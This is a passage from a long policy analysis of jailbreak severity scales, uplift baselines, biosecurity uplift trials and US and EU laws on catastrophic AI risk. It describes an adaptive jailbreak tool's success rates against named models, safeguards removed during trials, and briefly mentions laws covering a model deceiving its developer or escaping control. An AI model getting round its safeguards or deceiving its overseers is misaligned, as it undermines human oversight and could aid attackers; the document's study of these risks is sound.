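| Ease of discovery | Full score if the technique is public; 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | 3 if anyone can look it up; 0 if it takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure |

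Anthropic adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may then raise the level but may not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced a new and critical flaw in widely used software, even though the technique is narrow, or if the provider has no quick way to fix the weakness. The Forum groups the first two scores as severity and the last two as likelihood, and adds the two groups to get a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

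The gain over existing tools outweighs everything else on both scales. If the gain is zero, Anthropic stops scoring and classes the jailbreak as CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. The Forum likewise uses this score to limit the others. Its example is a jailbreak that gets a model to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell this service, so the jailbreak scores zero unless the model does it better than they do. The Forum adds that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that providers should deal with it through their ordinary policies.

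Anthropic's first score also depends on the quality of the answers. If only a few of a jailbroken model's many results work, the score falls because the attacker needs expert judgement to pick those out. Anthropic separates this expertise from skill at prompting models, which it counts under ease of use. A jailbreak may require a skilled prompter but give a beginner in computer security expert results, or it may be trivial to copy but useful only to professionals.

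Anthropic's top score for gain describes the help an attacker receives, while the Forum's, as Tom's Hardware reports it, compares the jailbroken model with a model that has no safeguards, so it partly measures how completely the safeguards failed. If the comparison is with the same model without safeguards, a complete jailbreak of a mediocre model could reach the top score with only a small advantage over existing tools. Revisions after the comment period may settle this point. Tom's Hardware found the two documents "strikingly similar" in other respects, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's.

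A technique's rating on either scale can change even if the model doesn't. The rating tends to rise once someone publishes the technique, because it becomes easier to discover, and to fall as other tools improve, because the technique then offers a smaller gain over them.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the falling rating with Log4Shell. This flaw in Log4j, a widely used component that records programs' activity, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw, and rates that jailbreak at different dates.

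The output is the same in all three of Anthropic's hypothetical cases. Two are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The baseline is therefore zero, so the entire discovery counts as a gain and the jailbreak receives a serious rating. In the other case, someone uses a present-day model. Everyone in the field knows about the flaw and every scanner detects it, so the attacker gains nothing, scoring stops at the first step, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

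Anthropic applies the same reasoning when it decides what Fable 5 may do. It tries to block "high-uplift" searches for vulnerabilities, meaning those that find flaws other widely available models cannot easily find. This baseline explicitly includes other AI models, which OpenAI and Google leave out in defining their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

The example suits computer security better than other fields. A scanner that detects Log4Shell helps a system's owner at least as much as an intruder, because the owner can install the patch. As such scanners become common, the attacker's advantage shrinks and fewer systems remain vulnerable, although some owners never update their software. Publishing the method for making a toxin makes nobody safer, even though the next person who explains it may add little. A finding of zero uplift is therefore more reassuring for a software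 flaw than for a weapon.

### Fixed and moving baselines

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears dangerous. Suppose 26% of novices could complete some harmful task with a newly released model. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 10% | 16 points |
| Today's tools, without generative AI | 16% | 10 points |
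| Today's tools, including other AI models | 24% | 2 points |

The objection to the last baseline is that each release raises it for the next, so a large increase in uplift can build up in small steps. A company that strengthens its safeguards only when a new model adds at least 5 points to what is already available could release five models in a row that each add 4 points, and never have to act. Novices would end up 20 points better off than when it started. Rivals' models also raise the baseline, as do open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. If open models stay only months behind the best hosted ones, most of the uplift from any hosted model would no longer be counted within a year of its release, although the danger to the public would be greater than before.

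OpenAI and Google avoid this when they define their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but both consider rivals' models when they choose their safeguards. Google looks at what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If similar models have few protections, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other company.

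For a single company, this reasoning is often sound, because refusing help that an attacker can get elsewhere protects nobody. It works less well for the industry, because the industry's own products largely make up the baseline. Even OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than the less careful company only keeps it slightly above a standard that may be falling. A legislature does not have to accept the companies' reasoning, since it can bind all the providers in its jurisdiction at once, but it has much less power over foreign developers and already downloaded copies of open models.

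The other objection is that providers assess their own models. Each company writes its own thresholds, chooses the baseline, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes much the same arrangement. Google leaves the decision to an internal body and acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

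Companies can also change their rules. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a rewrite was under way in August 2026. But Astra received its Critical label on September 1, and in late October Help Net Security was still describing the April 2025 thresholds.

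Companies that grade their own models have sometimes reached results that were inconvenient for them. OpenAI gave Astra a label that brought stricter requirements, and according to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 because it could save even experts substantial time. Both companies provide for outside review, but the company, or a body within its own structure, decides whether an outsider sees the evidence. OpenAI commits to independent testing when it judges that a model warrants it and good testing is available. Since April 2026, the trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

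A fixed baseline would stop providers from using earlier releases to excuse later ones, but over time it would class more and more public knowledge as dangerous. In the table, ordinary non-AI tools raised novices' success from 10% to 16% after 2021. A 2021 baseline would attribute those 6 percentage points to the new model, even though withholding the information would not remove them. With a baseline fixed in November 2021, an explanation of Log4Shell would always count as uplift, even for administrators who need it to repair their systems. Fixed baselines also become harder to test, because researchers can keep a control group away from chatbots but cannot give it the internet of 2021.

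Google's baseline is a reasonable compromise. It rises as textbooks, search engines and other ordinary sources improve, but a rival's chatbot does not lower the uplift that Google has to count. Its weakness is that ordinary sources are increasingly difficult to separate from AI models. Search engines now show answers written by AI, and a fact first obtained from a model may later appear on an ordinary website with no sign of its origin.

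Fixed and moving baselines also suit different decisions. A company deciding whether a model needs safeguards at all has good reason to leave rival models out of the baseline, because otherwise safety standards can slip across the whole industry. A security team deciding which of twenty reported jailbreaks to fix first should compare each one with what attackers can already do.

A ban on precise instructions would apply to individual answers, so it resembles the security team's decision more than the company's. But a security team can revise its ratings every week, while a provider has to know in advance what is lawful. If the law compared each answer with the tools available that day, as an exemption for public information effectively does, a model's account of Log4Shell could have been unlawful at the start of December 2021 and lawful by the end of the month. The provider would have had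 to notice the change, and a court hearing the case years later would have to work out what scanners could detect in the week of the answer.

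## What experiments on uplift have found

A ban on precise instructions would prevent little harm if the instructions gave wrongdoers no uplift. GAO's test had no comparison group, so it could not show whether they do. Several other teams have compared people who use a model with people who don't, almost always in biology. For cyberattacks, testers have mostly measured what a model can do by itself.

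### Four levels of evidence

Researchers cannot ask people to build a weapon, so they measure performance on substitute tasks, which range from exam questions to practical laboratory work. The tasks closest to a real attack are the hardest to study.

| Level | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | The model can answer questions that experts find hard | Whether a person would ask the right questions and understand the answers |
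| Written plan | A person with the model can write a plan that graders accept | Whether that person could carry it out |
| Controlled trial at a desk | How much better people do on computer-based tasks with the model than without it | Whether they would keep this advantage in a laboratory |
| Work in a physical laboratory | Whether people complete practical steps more often with the model | Whether they could get the materials and finish a whole project with a real weapon |

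Some studies of written plans also have a control group, so they belong to two of these levels.

### Knowledge tests and written plans

Models look most capable on written questions, the form of testing furthest from laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in experiments with viruses. The leading model answered 43.8% of its questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialties, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute uses open-ended questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Biology experts scored 44% on these, and by late 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%.

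These tests show that a model has the knowledge. But the question writer has already worked out what to ask, which is often the hard part for a beginner. Scores also fall when the tasks become more realistic. *LABBench2* (2026), a revised test of research skills in biology, requires models to write their own answers and find information in files. Their accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original version.

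A laboratory protocol, which gives step-by-step instructions for an experiment, is closer to what a ban would cover. The UK institute had non-experts write protocols for viral recovery, the production of live virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people who used AI models as for people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

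Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio of 4.7 does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the same odds ratio would mean that about 34% of the other group had, a gain of 24 percentage points. If half the internet group had succeeded, about 82% of the other group would have, a gain of 32 points.

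The institute scores protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. To check this scale, it had some protocols tested in a laboratory, and they proved feasible. This confirms that models can write workable instructions, but not that the non-experts in the study could have followed them.

AI companies run similar trials and report them in their system cards. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, it had novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable and says it contributed to the company's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The paper also warns that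 earlier uplift studies were very small, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

Later system cards report trials with trained biologists. With Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, biologists with PhDs did 1.97 times as well on a virus reconstruction task as they did with the internet alone. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 biologists. Those with a model averaged 64% of the available score, and those without one averaged 37%. None of them produced a fully viable plan. Uplift in planning is therefore not limited to beginners, but Anthropic ran these trials on its own products, and the scores don't measure a plan's chance of success.

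### Novices at a desk

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own trial, with 57 novices and eight sets of biology tasks. Ten participants from fields such as philosophy and English answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI models. The other 47 had a technical background and could program. Most of them did a single coding task, with or without models. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4 added halfway through.

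Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices with only the internet and 22.2% for experts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison may overstate the novices' ability relative to the experts'.

With models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's abstract states that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the claim, but 4.16 is again an odds ratio. The effect is still large, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) excludes 1, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

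The exception was a long virology task, on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models made no difference because everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start. An omission in the instructions and refusals by the models also affected this task. If the explanation about the paper is right, part of the uplift on other tasks came from finding and selecting published information, so a model can give uplift even when everything it says is already public.

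Models working alone often beat the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices evidently did not use the models as well as they could have, and more experienced users might gain more.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hindered the participants, because 89.6% of those with models gave no indication that they had difficulty overcoming them. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that participants reported little difficulty. Someone who never mentioned safeguards would count towards the 89.6%, and many of the test questions may not have triggered a refusal. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how well safeguards stop a person who is openly trying to cause harm.

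### The laboratory trial of 2025

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with all AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. Both groups first took a four-hour course on using language models.

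Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could spend up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were told only the goal of each task, and had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

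The researchers registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus), in advance. The scorers did not know which group had produced each sample. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study, but before they learned who had been in which group. The AI companies' Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had one representative on its advisory board. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

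Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. If models made no difference, chance would produce an advantage at least that large about 6% of the time (*P* = 0.059), so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% standard. The difference met that standard among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than those without.

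Models seem to have helped people start and make progress more than they helped them finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in assembling DNA. People with models asked for materials for this task sooner, but they chose correctly about as often as the others because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading a description of it.

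### Reading a difference of one success

The main result leaves open whether models give novices uplift in the laboratory. Slightly fewer people succeeded with models than without them, but so few succeeded in either group that two more successes among the people with models would have reversed the order. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

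Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given how rarely the internet group succeeded, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from a rough assumption about the effect and updates it with the results. The model uses data from all the tasks to estimate the effect on each one, and it allows for differences in individual skill. It estimates that AI assistance multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do such a task without AI, about 28% could do it with AI, though the interval allows for anything from 15% to 52%.

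In the statistical model, the probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%. The researchers ran this analysis only after the main test proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Its most useful finding is probably that mid-2025 AI models are unlikely to have made novices much more than two and a half times as successful at a typical task.

The UK institute reports more positive results from internal studies of laboratory work, in which novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no numbers for these studies and no success rate for people without a model. The link with heavier use is also hard to interpret, because people who get further in an experiment have more to ask about. In Hong's trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

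The experiments give strong evidence of uplift on written answers but little evidence of uplift in the practical work that an attack also requires. This is awkward for a legislature considering a ban on precise instructions, because the ban would apply to written answers but its purpose would be to prevent attacks.

### The Shanghai study of July 2026

*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (Zhida He, Xia Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on work led by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, seems to connect jailbreaks directly to laboratory results. Its abstract describes jailbreak tests followed by laboratory validation, and states that selected designs from the models "can be physically realized under controlled experimental settings".

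The paper's own section on laboratory results contradicts this. The team writes there that biosafety rules kept it from synthesising the hazardous proteins. It evaluated the designs with computer predictions, which may be right but are not laboratory evidence, and argued that production would be routine because the standard methods are mature.

The study does not measure uplift either. Its novice and its more knowledgeable attacker were roles in a simulation, not recruited participants. Nobody attempted the same tasks with only the internet, so the results have no baseline.

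The jailbreak tests are more informative. The team built an attack tool that adapts its requests to a model's replies, the approach that FAR.AI left out of its comparison, and gave it up to 18 attempts at each task. On a set of specialised biology tasks, the tool succeeded on 60% against GPT-5.5 and 26% against Claude Opus 4.8, models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. On a broader set, it succeeded on every task against 10 of the 14 models tested.

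The tool succeeded on individual tasks and could change its approach each time, so these results do not demonstrate a universal jailbreak. The team used GPT-4o, a language model, to classify which answers were dangerous, but did not establish that the answers were correct. The team also trained its tool on data from the collection that supplied the specialised tasks, which may have raised the success rates. The Shanghai laboratory develops its own language models, none of which was among the 14. The study adds to the evidence that people can jailbreak current models, but does not reliably measure how much they would gain from doing so.

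### Newer models, missing safeguards and stand-in tasks

Even a perfect trial would test models that most people no longer use by the time the results appear. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models released in 2026.

One of the trial's co-authors discusses the delay in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Four new leading models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, whereas a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The co-author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. This would work for hosted models but not for open-weight ones, which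 nobody can recall if a trial finds a problem.

Later models may well help more. The models often gave participants in Hong's study wrong DNA sequences, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, when not jailbroken, made few mistakes on Anthropic's DNA cloning questions. But better answers would not necessarily help someone whose cells die because of poor technique. To decide whether a particular model gives uplift, a court would probably have to rely on trials of its predecessors.

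Testers also often remove the safeguards instead of having people defeat them. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers. In a 2024 trial with 50 biologists and 50 students, OpenAI used a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions and found small improvements that were not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND instead gave participants public models in a 2024 study of attack planning, and refusals hindered them. RAND found no significant difference between plans made with and without models, but this may be because the safeguards worked rather than because the models had nothing useful to offer.

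Removing the safeguards is reasonable when a company wants to know how dangerous a model could be, but a ban on output concerns what people can get from the model as sold. People who want forbidden help from that model first have to find a jailbreak, which may make the answers worse, and they may lose their accounts before they finish. Hong's participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 each over the trial. Many such prompts would look harmless, but someone who needed forbidden help throughout would need a universal jailbreak. None of these trials measured how much novices achieve when they face these obstacles.

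For safety, Hong and colleagues chose harmless laboratory tasks that could not combine into anything dangerous. They also supplied the equipment and materials and simplified the DNA work. This made the trial easier than a real attack, in which the attacker would have to obtain everything and join the steps together. But an attacker might also have more time, stronger motivation and skilled accomplices. Methods for harmless experiments are widely available online, so the internet group may have had better information than it would for a weapon. These differences could bias the results in opposite directions, and no one has measured their combined effect.

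The trial also leaves out experts, who may be closer to being able to build a weapon. The METR post says that testing whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons will be substantially harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for something nobody has made before.

Estimating the risk of an attack from a trial result therefore still takes judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of Hong's trial found a much stronger result, a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. On that estimate, risk rises much more slowly than laboratory success, as one would expect if practical skill is only one of the obstacles.

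## How statutes define the forbidden help

Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed measures on AI models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, without waiting for better trials. They had to decide what kind of help counts, how much harm it must threaten and how closely the help and the harm must be connected. The measures regulate the companies that develop the largest models and leave people who misuse those models to ordinary criminal law.

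### "Precise instructions" in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would at first have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Its central term was "critical harm", meaning certain harms "caused or materially enabled" by such a model or a copy derived from it. The California Legislature listed four kinds:

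1. mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
2. mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carries out the attack or provides "precise instructions" for it;
3. mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a human did it;
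4. other grave harms of comparable severity.

The requirement of "precise instructions" therefore applied only to cyberattacks. For weapons, the bill set no minimum level of detail, so even general advice could count if it materially enabled the deaths. The bill defined 15 terms, including "fine-tuning" and "person", but left "precise instructions", "materially enabled" and "mass casualties" undefined.

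The phrase entered the bill late. In April 2024, the cyber clause covered any $500 million of damage "through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). By June the clause also covered mass casualties, but the version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) still did not mention instructions. The Assembly passed the bill with the phrase on August 28, so legislators must have added it during the summer.

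It is unclear who wanted the phrase. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted many late changes in response to Anthropic and other companies, but it does not mention this one. The phrase narrowed developers' responsibility. Under the June wording, a developer might have been responsible for an attack in which its model only wrote the emails that tricked employees into revealing their passwords. Under the final wording, the developer could be responsible only if the model carried out the attack or explained precisely how to do it.

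The April version also contained an explicit test of uplift, covering models that could enable harm "in a way that would be significantly more difficult" without them. In the final bill, legislators replaced this comparison with a simpler test that excluded harm from information people could reasonably get elsewhere.

Newsom's veto message did not object to any of these definitions. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting. A ban on output could avoid the first objection, since instructions for a weapon are equally dangerous whatever the size of the model that wrote them. But the ban would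 then also apply to small developers, who can least afford elaborate safeguards.

### "Expert-level assistance" in three state laws

A year later, Newsom signed a narrower law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which centres on "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

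SB 53 narrows SB 1047's definition more than it appears to. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts largely by itself. The definition therefore excludes a chatbot that gives a human hacker precise instructions for shutting down a hospital network, regardless of how many people die. It also excludes help with a conventional bomb, which is not a CBRN weapon. Neither of GAO's two scenarios, the bombing and the sabotage of the power grid, would normally count, because people would carry out both attacks without a CBRN weapon. SB 1047 might have covered them under its clause on harms "of comparable severity."

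"Expert-level assistance" also differs from "precise instructions". A specialist's explanation of why an experiment failed may be expert-level without listing any steps, while a recipe with exact quantities may be precise even if an incompetent amateur wrote it. "Expert-level assistance", the newer phrase, better describes the help that attackers may need most, such as troubleshooting, but SB 53 doesn't define it either.

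One fair reading is that the phrase describes the quality of an answer. On that reading, models have already met the standard on some written questions, since the leading model beat virologists in their own specialties. Another is that a model must provide the help an expert colleague would give over a whole project. The 2025 laboratory trial gives little reason to think that year's models could do this for novices.

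The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, was stricter in its first version. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention. The act prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

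In 2026, New York repealed that text and replaced it with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which defines catastrophic risk the same way SB 53 does. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that much of the replacement came from the California law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

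Illinois followed in July, when its governor signed the AI Safety Measures Act, SB 315, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* lists the act as taking effect on January 1, 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk is again consistent with California's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies a mandatory audit by an independent third party as the most notable addition.

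### What counts as public information

All three state laws exclude risks from information that is already public, as SB 1047 would have done. The original RAISE Act had no such exclusion. California added its exclusion while SB 53 was before the legislature, along with other changes intended to "address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

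The exclusion makes sense because a developer adds little danger when its model repeats what anyone can read in a library, and a law without the exclusion could discourage developers from letting their models explain ordinary chemistry. The two California versions define its scope differently.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| How easy to find | "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" | "publicly accessible" |
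| In what form | No requirement | "substantially similar form" |
| From what other source | Anything except a covered model or its derivatives | Anything except a foundation model |

SB 1047 required the information to be easier to find than SB 53 does. A thesis held only in one university's archive is publicly accessible if anyone may visit, but an ordinary person might never learn of it. Under SB 53, a developer could rely on that thesis, and perhaps also on a stolen document posted on a criminal forum, since the law does not require the publication to be lawful.

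SB 53 is stricter on the other two points. Its exclusion applies only if another source has the information in a similar form, so separate facts in several books may not be enough. That source also cannot be another foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of any size trained on broad data. SB 1047 ruled out only the very large models it covered and their derivatives. A developer could therefore have argued under SB 1047, but not under SB 53, that instructions were publicly accessible because a small open-weight model could give them.

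If a user posts a model's answer on a website, others can later find it without AI. A developer could then argue that the website is now a separate source, and a regulator could reply that the source is still the model. SB 53 does not settle this. The developer's reading would let a harmful answer become exempt because someone had spread it.

The exclusion would also cause a problem in court, because a developer relying on it would probably have to show where the information had already appeared. That evidence would be a guide to dangerous sources, so the court would have to keep it secret.

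### The European approach

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable, large-scale harm to public health, safety or security, but it has no minimum number of deaths and no phrase like "precise instructions". Providers must test their models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

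The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories must consider whether a model could significantly lower the barriers to a CBRN attack or a large cyberattack, or significantly increase the attack's impact. This is an uplift standard, much like the companies' own thresholds. Neither document separately excludes public information, but an exclusion would add little to the Code, because information that attackers can already get easily does not significantly lower a barrier.

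The table compares the American and European texts. Because the three state laws now on the books share one definition, they appear together.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act, first text (repealed) | SB 53, current RAISE Act, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of help | Any material help with CBRN weapons; "precise instructions" for cyberattacks | Any material help with CBRN weapons | "Expert-level assistance" with CBRN weapons | Significantly lower barriers to CBRN attacks or large cyberattacks, or greater impact |
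| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training such models | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Size of harm | Mass casualties; for cyberattacks, also $500 million in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | No figure |
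| Causal link | "Caused or materially enabled" | The same, with a further test if a person intervenes | "Materially contribute" | Actual or foreseeable effects |
| Public information | Excluded if an ordinary person can reasonably get it | No exclusion | Excluded if available in a "substantially similar form" | No separate exclusion |
| Main duty | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Appropriate safeguards; no deployment at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents; yearly audits in Illinois | Test models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents |

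### No law here forbids the answer itself

None of these texts makes it unlawful for a model to give a particular answer. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act came closest, because they prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But a developer could have violated that rule before its model gave anyone a harmful answer, and could have complied even if its model occasionally gave one, as long as the remaining risk was reasonable.

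The current state laws mainly require disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 notes that the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures and calls the law "very light-touch".

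SB 53 affects model output only indirectly, by requiring a large developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework promises to block help with biological weapons, that promise becomes a legal obligation. The developer can weaken the promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The penalty is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large. The first RAISE Act allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but BillTrack50 lists $1 million and $3 million for its replacement.

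Illinois's audits do little to change this. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed its first chamber, yearly audits start in 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor may find that a company skipped tests it had promised, but does not have to judge the model's individual answers.

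Even a serious jailbreak may go unreported. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could well have qualified. Under SB 53, every kind of critical safety incident but one requires actual harm, such as death, injury or the catastrophe itself. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If a tester obtains workable instructions for a weapon and nobody uses them, the developer has no incident to report. New York and Illinois set a reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but both kept this definition.

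### A ban in one sentence

GAO's report led senators to plan hearings, and someone may well propose to forbid the answers themselves. Drafters could assemble such a ban mostly from existing wording:

> The provider of an AI model shall not allow that model to give a user precise instructions that could materially enable an attack killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, unless the information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

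"Precise instructions" and "materially enable" come from SB 1047, while the number of victims and the exclusion follow SB 53. The sentence seems clear when applied to an openly requested, previously unpublished recipe for a nerve agent, but it is harder to apply to other cases.

Suppose a model takes facts from a textbook, a patent and several old journal articles and arranges them into a single workable plan. Whether the provider broke the law depends on how the words "substantially similar form" are read. If they apply to each fact separately, the exclusion covers the plan because every fact is already in print. If they apply to the plan as a whole, the provider broke the law because no version of the whole plan has been published. The second reading fits the purpose of the ban better, because finding and arranging public facts can be much of what a model contributes. GAO believed this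 was true of the plans it obtained.

The second reading also has a drawback, because a literature review for a vaccine laboratory is likewise a new arrangement of published facts, and its author may not know which combinations a court would consider dangerous. Legislators could limit the exclusion to information from a single source. A model could then lawfully summarise one review article but might violate the law by combining two.

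In another case, the model gives instructions, but no attack follows. Whether this is a violation depends on the meaning of "could". If it refers to what a capable attacker might do with the text, the violation is complete as soon as the user receives the answer. If it also takes the circumstances into account, instructions given to a government auditor might not count, because the auditor would never carry out an attack. The two readings might also lead to different conclusions about an answer with a mistake that only an expert could correct.

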